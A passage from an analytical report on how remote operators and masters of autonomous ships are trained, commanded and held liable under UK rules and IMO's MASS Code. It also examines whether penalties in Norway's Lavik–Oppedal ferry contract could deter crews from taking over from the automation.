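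The scheme may be hard to start. The MCA expects whoever trains and assesses operators on the job to hold the management-level certificate and to have at least 400 hours of remote service. But trainees can't get that certificate until somebody has assessed them. The agency will presumably have to make exceptions for the first assessors.

Marine engineers have a bigger problem because the framework does not yet include a remote engineering role, which is a considerable omission for vessels with nobody on board. Operators may ask engineers, technicians and other specialists for help during a watch, but the MCA has not set out what those people need to know about remote work.

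The framework reflects the interests of the organisations that helped to develop it. MCA (2025) lists equipment makers, maritime colleges, the Nautical Institute, the officers' union Nautilus, and operators of uncrewed vessels such as Fugro and Ocean Infinity. SeaBot Maritime also took part. The MCA recognised its course with the University of Plymouth against MGN 703 in 2026, according to Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026). These organisations know the work well, but some employ officers, represent them or sell them training. The MCA intends to collect feedback and review the framework every year.

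### Whom OMS Group hires

Companies can set higher standards than the rules require. At its Singapore centre, OMS Group puts master mariners in charge of its uncrewed survey vessels. The company says it also employs master mariners with valid STCW certificates as the vessels' pilots. The pilots work with qualified surveyors and offshore technicians, according to Ocean News' *OMS Group Strengthens Global Uncrewed Survey Capability*.

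These employees trained together for two weeks at the manufacturer's site in La Ciotat, France. Wylie (2026) reported in *OMS Group Completes Intensive USV Operator Training* that the course followed successful sea tests of the vessel. The course covered piloting, maintaining communications, basic mechanical and electronic engineering, survey data and emergencies. OMS has therefore divided the expertise among several people but given each some knowledge of the others' work.

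OMS presents its use of certified seafarers as a sign of professional discipline, which may reassure customers who have no established standard for judging remote operators. But OMS was advertising its services, and it gave no results comparing master mariners with other pilots. Its hiring does show that at least one company values experienced officers, even for survey vessels that someone with a lesser certificate might legally be able to operate.

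### Three applicants for one post

Suppose a British company wants a remote operator to keep navigational watches over an 18-metre uncrewed survey boat. Three people apply. A marine engineer has an STCW watchkeeping certificate and five years in engine rooms. A newly certified mate has an STCW certificate but has never operated a vessel remotely. A survey-drone pilot has spent three years steering small uncrewed boats on lakes and has no maritime certificate. The company follows the UK pilot framework and also checks the applicants against the European proposal and the MASS Code.

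| Applicant | UK pilot framework | European proposal | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine engineer | Needs an accepted certificate for navigation before taking the course | Can take the basic programme, presumably for an engineering role | Meets the STCW level for machinery but not for navigation |
| Newly certified mate | Can take the 40-hour course | Can take the 15-week basic programme and 15 weeks of training on the job | Meets the STCW level but needs remote training, whose length the flag state decides |
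| Survey-drone pilot | Needs an accepted maritime certificate before taking the course | Needs a watch officer's certificate first | Depends on whether the flag state accepts other proof of competence |

The mate is the easiest to appoint. After the British course, the company would have to train the mate on its own procedures, centre and boat, and make sure the mate had the radio and cyber security training in MGN 703. The mate could then keep a watch but not serve as master without further remote service, the second course and a higher maritime certificate.

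The European route would take the same person 30 weeks. Part of the difference is probably due to the vessels, since Jung and colleagues were planning for ferries and large cargo ships, while the British framework is for small boats. But the mate holds the same maritime certificate in both cases, and the two schemes differ greatly in how much further training they require of a qualified officer before working ashore.

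The engineer could help the company in another post, such as looking after the machinery of several vessels from the centre, and the European proposal provides training for that. Under the British framework, the company would have to decide what training to give its engineer. The engineer would have to qualify as a navigator to take this job, however well they understood the boat's propulsion.

The drone pilot has the most practice at remote steering, but this experience doesn't replace a maritime certificate under the British or European scheme. In the UK, the pilot could observe the course with a letter from an employer, but could not take the assessment or receive a certificate. Getting a workboat certificate first would probably be the quickest way to qualify. Under the MASS Code, a flag state could perhaps assess the pilot's knowledge of navigation and the collision regulations and fill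 the gaps with shore training, as Plawenn-Salvini and Gudmestad's argument would suggest, though a stricter flag state would require time at sea.

The schemes let a mate make up for a lack of remote practice by taking a course, but they refuse admission to a pilot who lacks sea experience. This may be right, since a boat on a lake meets less traffic than one on the open coast, and three years of steering may not teach someone how a fishing vessel or a large ship will behave. But none of the competence studies tested people like the mate and the pilot on the same remote watch, so the rules rest on professional judgement about how much each kind of experience is worth.

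### Are remote operators seafarers in labour law?

Remote operators, whatever their background, may work under different labour law from a ship's crew. The Maritime Labour Convention, the main treaty on seafarers' working conditions, defines seafarers as people who work on board a ship and gives them rights concerning contracts, rest, leave, medical care and travel home. *From National Rules to Global Norms* notes that traditional interpretations emphasise physical presence on board, although legal scholars argue that states could adapt maritime conventions to unmanned ships by interpreting or amending them.

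Governments have known about the problem for years. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) recorded in its *Report of IMO meeting September 2019* (2019) that negotiators had identified the definition of a seafarer and the status of the remote operator as potential gaps in the rules. IMO's safety committee later agreed that labour and social issues were a matter for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency responsible for labour standards. The draft that Germany circulated in 2025 mentions this decision and includes a tentative provision on taking social and labour rules into account, but the manning chapter that IMO adopted has no equivalent provision.

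Under the Code, flag states should consider fatigue, hours of rest, health and welfare when they decide how many remote operators a ship needs, because these conditions affect safety. The same chapter does not cover pay, leave or employment contracts. An operator who goes home after each shift would have little use for a right to repatriation, but could lose other protections if neither seafarers' law nor ordinary labour law clearly applied. It is harder to determine which law applies if the ship is registered in one country and the remote operations centre is in another.

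In MGN 703, the MCA draws on both kinds of law, directing employers to British rules on working time, workplace safety and display screens, and to guidance on seafarers' fatigue and watchkeeping. It recommends breaks with fresh air and natural light to counter screen fatigue. None of this settles whether the operator is legally a seafarer. The mate in the example could need a seafarer's certificate to get the job and renew it through years of remote watches, but still have the employment rights of an office worker.

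## Who is in command when the master is ashore?

A remote operator may keep a navigational watch from land, but somebody still has to command the ship. In the MASS Code, IMO keeps the office of master but allows the person who holds it to work ashore. The main rules on command are:

- The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever its mode of operation.
- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
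- If crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too.
- Several masters may serve on one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any given time.
- When command passes to a centre, within a centre or between centres, the new master should first have enough time, resources and procedures to build situational awareness and get to know the ship and the centre.

The master is required to be on board with the crew, which greatly limits remote command. A cargo ship with even one engineer aboard should have its master there too. Command from shore is therefore limited to ships with nobody aboard, and large cargo ships of that kind are still at the planning stage.

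Read literally, the requirement also applies when a technician comes aboard for an hour or when the ship has rescued people from the sea. IMO wrote no exception, but it can hardly have meant the requirement to cover rescues, because it also expects rescued people to have a way of contacting the centre.

The master has command of the whole ship, while control means acting on a particular process, such as steering. A remote operator can therefore steer a ship whose master is on board. To prevent two people from steering at once, IMO expects only one location to have control at a time. Both the ship and the remote centre should clearly show which location that is, and the ship should remain under control throughout a transfer.

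### Oversight, alerts and records

IMO expects the people who manage an autonomous ship's operation, such as a master or remote operator, to be "always" able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions. It also expects them to have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they assume responsibility.

These two expectations can both be met only if the software alerts a standby operator early enough to catch up. IMO does not specify how early, and the time people need varies widely. But IMO does say that the override control should be simple to operate, work independently of the navigation system and give control immediately.

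The master also has to approve the voyage plan. The navigation system should be unable to use or change a plan until the master has verified and approved it. During the voyage, the system may follow the route within set limits, and should alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan.

The master should receive alerts at all times, but only the operator in charge of a task should be able to acknowledge or silence its alerts. Other workstations may show them for information. The master and the operator could therefore each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. To help avoid this, IMO wants an action at one workstation to be visible at all the others concerned.

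Before the ship enters service, the flag state approves a summary of which tasks belong to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' workload. A separate document on minimum staffing should state whether each post is on board or ashore. Crew and remote operators may share a watch if they have clear lines of authority. IMO leaves the company to define those lines, so a company could follow the prescribed format and still divide the work vaguely.

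The systems should record enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote commands and automated decisions. The company should keep these records for at least 30 days and give them to investigators on request. Thirty days should be long enough after a collision, when people know at once that they need the data, but a near miss reported six weeks later could be harder to reconstruct.

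### How IMO's committees debated the master's role

In April 2023, a joint working group of three IMO committees, covering safety, legal matters and port formalities, agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master with the means to intervene. It also agreed that the master might not need to be on board.

The group met again in May 2024. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records one delegation's view that the existing rules on safety management implied a master on board, and that moving responsibility ashore without clear conditions could undermine those rules. The group agreed that masters can delegate certain tasks but not their overriding authority and responsibility.

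Delegates also discussed what would happen if the master was ashore, the crew was on board and the connection failed. One suggestion was that someone on board with a master's qualifications could take on the master's tasks until the connection returned. Others thought qualifications alone would not be enough to decide who could step in. Another concern was that frequent changes of master between watches at a centre could make it hard to exercise the master's authority, although frequent changes are common on ferries.

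The group passed the question of a master ashore with crew aboard to the safety committee. By March 2025, Germany and its co-sponsors had proposed that the master should be on board with the crew, and IMO adopted this rule. It largely solves the problem of the lost connection, because the crew still have their master, but it also rules out some of the smaller onboard crews that remote command might have allowed.

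The co-sponsors' draft required a new remote master to be fully familiar with the ship and the centre. IMO added that the master must be able to establish situational awareness. This is useful because someone who knows a ship well may still be unaware of a tanker crossing its bow.

Two other questions remained open:

- **Which tasks may the master delegate?** In May 2026 the safety committee agreed that it did not need separate provisions on this "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).
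- **May one person command several ships?** The joint group supported this in principle in 2023 but wanted a detailed discussion of the conditions. Germany and the co-sponsors later pointed out that nobody had held that discussion and proposed leaving it until IMO had more practical experience.

The adopted Code allows each ship only one master at a time, but does not expressly stop a master from commanding more than one ship. A centre may operate several ships, but each ship then needs its own staffing document, and each flag state involved has to approve a joint plan for the centre's watches. Adding a second ship to a centre may also mean reviewing the original approval. These rules help ensure that the centre has enough people, but they don't establish how many ships one master can command safely.

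### One voyage with two handovers

Suppose a cargo ship sails along a coast from one port to another. One company owns and manages it, and another runs the remote operations centre. Captain Berg takes the ship out of port with an engineer aboard. Offshore, they both leave by boat, and Captain Silva, who is at the centre, takes command. The next morning a cooling pump fails near the destination, so an engineer must go aboard to repair it. Captain Holt goes too and takes over command from Silva, while a remote operator steers.

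Under IMO's rules, they would divide the decisions roughly as follows.

| | Leaving port | Coastal passage | Approach and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Master** | Berg commands and steers from the bridge | Silva commands from the centre, approves changes to the voyage plan and can override the software | Holt commands on board and can take control from the centre |
| **Remote operator** | Monitors but cannot steer, because the bridge has control | Keeps the watch and can take over from the software | Steers under Holt's command |
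| **Engineer** | Runs the machinery under Berg's command | Can diagnose faults from shore but not repair them | Repairs the pump and can stop others from starting it remotely |
| **Ship's company** | Sets the conditions for leaving the ship without a crew | Maintains procedures and emergency plans | Sends Holt and the engineer |
| **Centre's company** | Makes sure the centre is ready to take over | Provides enough qualified operators | Keeps an operator available while the centre has control |

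The centre's company can have its own safety management system, with a certificate for the company and one for each centre. This system supplements the one the ship's company maintains, so the ship's company still has to decide how the two fit together.

On a strict reading of the rules, command at the first handover passes as the last person climbs down the ladder. Berg should be in command while anyone is on board. Once everyone has left, Silva has to be master, because a master may be on the ship or at a centre but not in a departing boat. A sensible company would have Silva follow the ship for some time beforehand so that she could take over immediately. IMO does not specify who decides whether she is ready, or what Berg should do if she isn't and the boat can't wait.

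If the company sent only an engineer to repair the faulty pump, Silva would be ashore with someone on board, contrary to IMO's rule. A master must therefore go aboard too, even if the master has nothing to do with the repair.

Holt should take command on boarding but may know less about the surrounding traffic than Silva does. The specific rule about giving a new master enough time covers transfers to, within and between centres, but does not mention transfers from a centre back to a ship. Holt would have to rely on the general rule that onboard crew should have ample time to understand the situation before taking responsibility. A company could brief Holt in the boat, but that would be hard to do properly in bad weather.

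Once Holt is in command, the remote operator still controls the steering. If Holt wants to turn and the operator disagrees, Holt's decision prevails. Holt should also be able to take control on the bridge, after which the centre can no longer steer. The two could still misunderstand each other during an urgent manoeuvre, especially if Holt thinks an order is enough and the operator thinks Holt is taking over.

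Authority during the passage is less clear. Silva cannot stay awake throughout a long voyage. The centre could appoint a new master for every watch, or Silva could sleep while a remote operator keeps the watch and calls her when necessary. If the software then proposes a detour around a fishing fleet, the operator may be able to accept a small deviation, but a new voyage plan needs Silva's approval. Because IMO has not listed the tasks that a master may delegate, the company would have to decide when a deviation becomes a new voyage plan.

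The centre's manager might also want to move Silva's operator to another ship in difficulty. IMO preserves the master's overriding authority, so Silva could insist that her ship needs the operator. But the operator works for the centre's company, and the other ship's master may make the same demand. The staffing plan should provide enough people for both ships. If it doesn't, the Code has no rule on which master has priority.

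### The capability gap

Silva's position would be hardest if the connection to the ship failed. She is responsible "at all times", but she could not see what was happening or give orders. The ship should enter a fallback state. If another vessel then approaches, what happens depends mostly on choices the ship's designers and flag state made months earlier.

A ship may have a master who is clearly responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to do the job. Leite Neves da Luz (2026), who studies international law at Dalhousie University in Canada, calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. The paper compares it with the more familiar "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what a machine does.

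The argument identifies four things that command depends on:

1. **Knowledge.** The master needs accurate information and has to understand the basis for what the software proposes. This need not mean following every calculation, as long as the master can judge whether the result is reliable in the present conditions.
2. **Time.** A slow connection, a confusing screen or very fast automation can leave no real opportunity to intervene.
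3. **Organisation.** Everyone must know who has authority over whom, which is harder when a centre looks after several ships.
4. **Evidence.** Investigators must be able to establish afterwards what happened and whether anyone could realistically have intervened.

Leite Neves da Luz also links these conditions to the flag state's duties under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 requires a state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships and to ensure that each is in the charge of a qualified master. Article 98 requires it to make masters help people in danger at sea. A state could appoint a master and still fail in these duties if the ship and the centre were too poorly equipped for the master to carry them out.

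There are still good reasons to name one master. If the remote operator and the engineer disagree about whether the ship should move, the master can decide. Port authorities and rescue services know whose decision they need. After an accident, the companies cannot simply pass the blame around by saying that nobody was in charge. A master who expects to answer for the voyage also has a strong reason to demand better cameras, a more reliable connection or another operator before it begins.

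Leite Neves da Luz calls keeping a human master an important regulatory choice. The disagreement is about how much the appointment achieves. Appointing a master can make people more careful before a voyage but cannot give them control once it is under way. When Silva's connection fails, she loses her view of the ship even though everyone knows who the master is.

The effect of making masters responsible depends largely on whether they can refuse command. If Silva can say that the connection is too weak and stop Berg from leaving the ship, her responsibility gives her a way to improve safety. But if the company can easily replace her with someone more willing, making her responsible may only determine who gets the blame. The Code preserves the master's overriding authority but has no specific rule about refusing a handover to a centre.

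The argument that the rules leave a capability gap is persuasive, but there is little evidence yet about how often the gap will occur. Leite Neves da Luz gives no example of a remote master who lacked the means to act, and the Code has been in effect for only five months. IMO has also tried to prevent the problem, for instance by advising against giving remote operators any task they can't carry out safely from the centre. A gap could still arise if a company ignored this advice, or followed it in normal conditions but had no good plan for a lost connection.

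Leite Neves da Luz suggests that IMO could collect evidence on changes of command between centres, poor connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships, attempts to override the software under time pressure, and software updates that change who does what. Near misses and failed interventions would probably be more useful than a count of voyages without accidents, because a master may never have to use their authority on an uneventful voyage.

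### Responsibility and legal liability

Under the Code, the master has an operational duty to see that people and systems operate the ship safely. Liability is a separate legal question of who must pay for damage or face punishment. Leite Neves da Luz points out that IMO does not settle civil or criminal liability in the Code, or decide to whom the software's actions should be attributed.

Suppose the ship hits a fishing boat during Silva's passage. The software misjudged the boat's course, the remote operator noticed late, and a delay in the connection held up the override. Silva was responsible for the ship's safe operation, but a court would not necessarily find her negligent. It could hold the shipowner liable instead, and the owner might then try to recover the money from the centre's company or the software developer. The outcome would depend on the contracts and on national law, including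 whether the law treats a remote operator employed by another company as one of the ship's crew.

Before IMO adopted the Code, one state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy, IMO reported. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. Under strict liability, the fishing boat's owner would not have to prove that anyone was at fault, which would make a claim much easier when the cause lies somewhere among the software, the connection and two companies' staff. It would not determine who should ultimately bear the cost, or help Silva decide what to do.

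The Code could still affect court cases indirectly. Leite Neves da Luz suggests that how governments apply it may influence what they and the industry consider reasonable. A company that ignored IMO's non-binding advice on handovers might then find it harder to argue that it had taken proper care.

A centre in another country adds a difficulty, because the flag state has authority over the ship but the centre is on another state's territory. Some delegates to the joint working group were concerned about how a flag state could inspect such a centre, and one noted that a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. IMO's legal committee had already concluded that the two states would need suitable arrangements. IMO recorded that the joint group saw no need to take the matter further. Flag states will therefore have to negotiate these arrangements as centres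 open abroad.

### The timetable for binding rules

In May 2026, IMO's safety committee approved an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the Code works in practice. The committee's working group ran out of time to design it.

The committee's December 2026 session has not begun; IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December. In May the committee agreed in principle to set up the working group again for this session. The group's draft instructions are to design the experience-building phase, including a reporting form and specifications for a shared data store, and to prepare requests to IMO's specialised sub-committees. Several delegations had already asked for the phase to examine the roles of the master and the centre.

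According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), work on a mandatory code will follow in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO reported that several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider.

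If IMO keeps to the timetable, it will start drafting about a year after governments can begin reporting under an agreed design. Few large ships are likely to have sailed under a remote master by then, so the first binding rules on command may rest largely on trials, experience with small vessels and expert judgement.

### Passenger ferries

None of these rules applies directly to a passenger ferry. In 2023 the safety committee limited the Code to cargo ships and left for a later stage the question of whether including passenger ships is feasible, according to the International Union of Marine Insurance's *Report of 107th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2023). The Code also excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. It applies to other cargo ships only if the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

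National law governs the master's role on a remotely operated ferry on a domestic route, and it generally assumes that the master is on board. Grönberg found that the shipmaster's role is one of the legal obstacles in Sweden. MF Estelle avoids much of the problem because its operator is aboard. A company that wanted to move the master ashore would probably need an exemption or a change in the law.

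Britain has gone further by allowing remote operators to serve as masters of small uncrewed vessels under its pilot framework. A national authority can therefore accept a master ashore, but the same authority might not accept one for a passenger ferry, because passengers may need someone on board to calm them, treat an injury or get them off the boat.

A government that wanted to regulate remote ferries could not simply copy IMO's rules for cargo ships. Under those rules, passengers would count as people on board, so the master would have to be aboard for every crossing that carried them. That would rule out having the master in a centre on those crossings, as in the MF Estelle simulation.

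The government could keep the rule and require the host on board to be a qualified master, with a remote operator steering. Passengers would have someone on board with clear authority, but the company would need qualified people both on board and ashore and would save little on staff. Alternatively, the government could let the master stay ashore and give the host certain powers, such as stopping the ferry or ordering an evacuation. It would then have to decide what the host may do when the connection fails, a question that IMO's joint working group could not settle for cargo ships.

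## Do unclear roles and penalties delay the decision to take control?

A host allowed to stop a ferry and a remote operator allowed to take over the steering must still decide when to act. Unclear roles can slow these decisions, and penalties may slow them further. On Norway's Lavik–Oppedal crossing, the ferry company Fjord1 faces penalties if too few departures run without human intervention. Two researchers have warned that this could make crews hesitate to intervene, but they give no measurements of how such penalties affect takeovers at sea.

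### From noticing a problem to taking control

Suppose a ferry is approaching the quay slightly too fast in a gusty wind, with a host aboard and a remote operator supervising from shore. Before taking control, one of them has to notice the speed, realize that the automation will not correct it, and decide that it is their place to act. Uncertainty about roles can delay each of these steps, as can unrelated problems such as a poor camera image.

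| Step | What the remote operator may be unsure about |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Should I be watching the speed, or waiting for an alert? |
| Understanding | Am I expected to check what the software plans to do? |
| Deciding | Is this up to me, the master or the host? What happens to me if the takeover proves unnecessary? |
| Acting | Has somebody else already taken control? |

A standby operator, who waits for the system to ask for help, may do exactly what the company wants and still notice the speed later than a backup operator would. If the company has never said which kind of operator it wants, two people on successive shifts may do the job differently.

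Operators in Asplund and Ulfvengren's simulations sometimes failed to investigate a warning because they expected the ship to handle an ordinary meeting with another ship by itself. This would be a plain mistake if their job was to check every warning, but more understandable if they were there only for situations the ship could not handle.

Uncertainty about authority and blame matters most when the operator is deciding whether to take control. An operator who is unsure of their authority may call the master first, and one who fears blame for an unnecessary takeover may wait a few seconds to see whether the ferry brakes by itself.

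Companies can settle some of these questions in advance. *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control* uses a planned Norwegian passenger ferry as its example. The chapter compares the proposed design with the applicable rules, then uses the gaps to develop operating procedures. These include decision criteria for a safety supervisor and for the supervision centre ashore, and the information each needs. Such criteria should save time in situations that somebody foresaw, but in others people still have to work out who should decide.

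### Takeover times and supervision of several vessels

Shyshova and colleagues (2024) reported takeover times above 20 seconds on highly automated inland vessels. MF Estelle averages about two metres per second on its crossing, so in 20 seconds it would travel roughly 40 metres, more than three times its length. Such a delay might be harmless in open water but far too long close to a quay.

Total takeover time alone does not show how much of the delay comes from unclear roles. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups the same vessel, screens and emergency, but telling only one group exactly when to take over and that the company would support them. A difference in takeover time would then be due to the instructions.

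A slower takeover is sometimes safer. Aalberg points out that accidents are particularly likely when control passes from automation to people. An operator who takes control before understanding the situation may turn the wrong way or interrupt a manoeuvre that was about to work. Some delay is therefore useful if the operator uses it to understand the situation, but not if it goes into working out who is in charge.

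An operator who supervises several vessels must sometimes decide which one to help first. Suppose one operator watches four ferries, each of which needs attention for two minutes in every hour, at random times. About one request in ten would arrive while another ferry already needed attention. In practice, fog or a strong wind can affect all four ferries at once, so the requests would probably cluster and the operator would be busiest in the conditions that are hardest for the automation.

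A rule for which ferry to help first, such as the one nearest the quay, would be useful. The company would also have to say who looks after the others in the meantime. If a second operator is supposed to step in, that person needs to know this before the alerts arrive.

### The Lavik–Oppedal contract

Lavik–Oppedal is a busy car ferry crossing on the E39, a trunk road north of Bergen. Fjord1 (2024) announced in January 2024 that it had signed a contract with the Norwegian Public Roads Administration to run the crossing with four ferries from 2026 to 2034. The company is to automate 23 functions, which together should allow the ferries to sail the route by themselves from 2027. A control centre on land is to monitor them and be able to operate them remotely.

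The roads administration had used a contract this way before. In 2015 the same crossing got Ampere, the world's first fully electric car and passenger ferry, and virtually all new Norwegian ferries now have electric propulsion. Dag Hole, the administration's ferry director, said it had a tradition of using its purchasing power to speed up change, previously to zero emissions and now to automation.

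Ocean Autonomy Cluster's April 2026 article *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* describes the targets. From 2027, the ferries must complete at least 10 per cent of departures without human intervention and operate without it for five consecutive days. By 2034, the requirements rise to 80 per cent of departures and 20 consecutive days. The company must log every manual override, and it may face penalties of up to NOK 240 million if it misses the targets.

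The pressure to limit human intervention began with the bidding. In *Konkurransegrunnlag Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal*, the rules for the competition that opened in November 2022, the roads administration gave 60 of 100 points for price, 30 for automation and 10 for feasibility. The automation points covered four areas:

- navigation, including docking, crossing and handling alarms (10 points)
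- technical functions such as propulsion and electrical power (10 points)
- loading and unloading (5 points)
- evacuation and firefighting (5 points)

The assessors were to consider how far each bidder automated the work with the least possible human intervention, how robust the solutions seemed, and how well the control centre could monitor and operate the ferries. A bidder therefore could not win these points merely by leaving people out.

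A bidder whose navigation score was 20 per cent below the best would lose two points, the same as for a price about 3 per cent above the lowest. Bidders also had to commit to having certain functions in operation on each ferry by 1 January of certain years, and would face sanctions if they broke these commitments. An ambitious promise could help a company win the contract but expose it to penalties later.

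Under this type of contract, all ticket revenue goes to the roads administration and the company receives a fixed payment. Fjord1 therefore cannot make up for a penalty by attracting more passengers.

### What counts as an intervention?

How much the penalties discourage takeovers depends on what counts as an intervention and whether any are exempt for safety reasons. The published account of the targets does not make either clear. The tender rules place the sanctions in a separate section of the contract and an annex on automation, and the parties may have changed the terms during negotiations in 2023.

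Several ordinary actions might or might not count as taking control. The officer on another Norwegian ferry who steered across the waves to reduce rolling clearly took over, although the automation had not failed. A remote operator who slows a ferry slightly while the software keeps steering has adjusted the automation without replacing it. A captain who presses a button to start auto-docking may only be using the system as its makers intended. The targets are much harder to meet if all three actions count as taking control than if only full manual control does.

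According to Workboat365, Fjord1 intended to introduce auto-crossing and auto-docking in 2027 and autonomous navigation in 2028. If the ferries cannot give way by themselves in 2027, a crew member will have to do it whenever another vessel has priority, and that crossing could then fail to count towards the first year's target.

Exempting safety takeovers from penalties would remove much of the difficulty if crews trusted the exemption. They would need to know in advance that it covered takeovers based on an uneasy feeling, since an operator can't wait for others to decide whether the danger is real.

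### Which ferries are in service?

The contract began on 1 September 2026 without the new ferries. Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported four days earlier that the Turkish shipyard Tersan was late completing them. For the first months, Fjord1 planned to use two of its own older ferries and two belonging to Norled, the previous operator. It expected the four new ferries during the autumn and planned to test them before bringing them into service one at a time.

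Other reports suggest that the new ferries were ready much earlier. The Motorship's *Integrated systems power autonomous ferry rollout* and Maritimt Magasin's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* both describe all four deliveries as complete after the launch of the last two, which The Motorship dates to February 2026. A shipyard launches a ship by putting the hull in the water, often months before delivering the finished vessel, so the reports may have confused the two. Shippax's later and more detailed account is more convincing.

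It is uncertain whether any of the four ferries had entered service by December 2026. Any that had were not necessarily sailing autonomously, because Fjord1 had planned the automation for 2027 onwards. The disputed targets had therefore not yet taken effect, and takeovers on the older ferries could not show how crews would respond to them.

The delay could make the first year harder because, unless the roads administration adjusts the targets, Fjord1 will have less time to test the ferries and train their crews before interventions start to count. Crews will also know least about what the automation can do during that year, and will have the most reason to take over as a precaution.

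### Aalberg and Alsos's warning

Aalberg and Alsos are concerned about uncertain situations; they do not expect crews to ignore an obvious danger. Aalberg told Ocean Autonomy Cluster that an operator will sooner or later feel a need to intervene because a system has failed, they don't trust it, or something seems wrong. In such cases, "sanctions may raise the threshold for taking control".

Alsos argued that logging every intervention and linking it to penalties inevitably affects how operators think and act. The two researchers want companies to encourage crews to intervene when necessary. The article includes no reply from the roads administration or Fjord1.

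Other research on ferry crews makes the warning plausible. Aalberg has seen contracts influence decisions such as whether to speed up slightly to keep to the timetable. The crews who used auto-crossing to save energy, or ignored early docking alarms for a smoother approach, also adjusted their use of the automation to suit the job. But Aalberg and Alsos fear that operators might hold back from a takeover they think safety requires, and none of these crews did that.

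The roads administration could argue that it needs a target. Without one, a company could install expensive automation at public expense and let crews leave it off. The log of interventions can also show developers where the automation performs badly. These are good reasons to measure interventions and to expect fewer of them as the software improves, but weaker reasons to attach a possible financial penalty to each one, whatever its cause.

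It is also unclear how a penalty on the company would affect the person at the controls. Aalberg expects both the company and the crew to feel the consequences. A manager might mention the previous month's interventions at a meeting, or compare one captain's record with another's, without telling anyone not to take over. Or the company could absorb the penalties and never discuss them with the crew. The same contract could therefore have quite different effects on two ferries.

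### How a penalty raises the threshold for acting

A simple calculation shows how the effect could work. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose an operator is watching a ferry approach the quay and is unsure whether the automation will slow it down in time. A takeover would certainly prevent a collision. The operator should act when

chance of a collision × harm from a collision > cost of acting.

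Dividing both sides by the harm gives the threshold, the lowest chance of a collision that justifies taking control. If a collision would cause NOK 10 million of harm and a takeover would cost NOK 1,000 in lost time and energy, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.

If each takeover also adds NOK 99,000 to the penalties the company expects to pay, the cost of acting becomes NOK 100,000, and the threshold rises a hundredfold to 1 in 100.

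| Chance of a collision | Expected harm | Take over without a penalty? | Take over with a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NOK 100 | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | NOK 10,000 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 10 | NOK 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |

The penalty changes the decision only when the danger is neither obvious nor negligible, which fits Aalberg's distinction between clear danger and uncertainty.

For society, the takeover at 1 in 1,000 is still worthwhile because it costs NOK 1,000 and prevents an expected NOK 10,000 of harm. The penalty leaves the company worse off for taking over, but it doesn't make the takeover more dangerous or wasteful, because it only moves money from the company to the roads administration.

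Almost all such takeovers would look unnecessary afterwards. If operators took over 1,000 times at this level of risk, they would prevent one collision on average, and the ferry would have docked safely by itself the other 999 times. Anyone who read the log without knowing what the operators had seen could easily conclude that they were too nervous. A safety exemption that required investigators to prove the automation would have failed would therefore exclude most of the takeovers it ought to protect.

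Fear of blame for a collision, by contrast, encourages operators to take control sooner. Alsos says the maritime sector tends to hold the captain responsible even when technology or the organisation contributed to an accident. If this made a collision seem twice as bad to the operator, the risk at which they would take control despite the penalty would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. They would still wait for a much higher risk than without the penalty, and would have reason to fear the consequences whether or not they took control.

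Operators don't do this arithmetic, and they can rarely tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Taking over can also create risks, which should count against taking over. The calculation shows in which direction a penalty would shift the decisions of people who respond to it, but not how strongly real crews would respond.

### How one takeover ends a 20-day run

The requirement for consecutive days could discourage takeovers more than the percentage target does. Suppose the crossing has 100 departures a day, or 2,000 in 20 days. A target of 80 per cent allows people to intervene on 400 of them, so one extra takeover made out of caution hardly matters. But if all 20 days must be free of intervention, a single takeover on the last afternoon forces the company to start again from the first day.

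A takeover on the second day of a run would then waste one day of progress, while a takeover on the twentieth would waste 19. The danger to the ferry may be the same on both days, but anyone who knows the count has more reason to hesitate on the twentieth.

The average time to complete a run also depends heavily on how often people take over. The figures below are based on three assumptions: takeovers occur at random, any takeover ends the run, and the run covers all four ferries together.

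| Takeovers | Departures without a takeover | Average wait for a 5-day run | Average wait for a 20-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 departures | 99.9% | 7 days | 67 days |
| 1 in 200 departures | 99.5% | 29 days | More than 150 years |

The company easily exceeds the 80 per cent target in both cases. It can expect to complete a 20-day run within a few months if there is one takeover per 1,000 departures, but would almost certainly not complete one during the contract if there is one per 200.

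These results depend on details of the contract. If the company could meet the requirement with a run by a single ferry making 25 departures a day, the average wait at the higher takeover rate would fall from more than 150 years to about three months. Takeovers would probably also cluster in bad weather, making long uninterrupted runs more likely in calm periods. But under any version of the rule, a company close to the target gains a great deal from avoiding a few more takeovers, whether through better software or a crew that is more reluctant to take control.

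### How to tell caution from better software

Once the automated ferries are running, the log will record how often people take over. A drop in takeovers could mean either that the automation needed less help or that crews were tolerating more risk.

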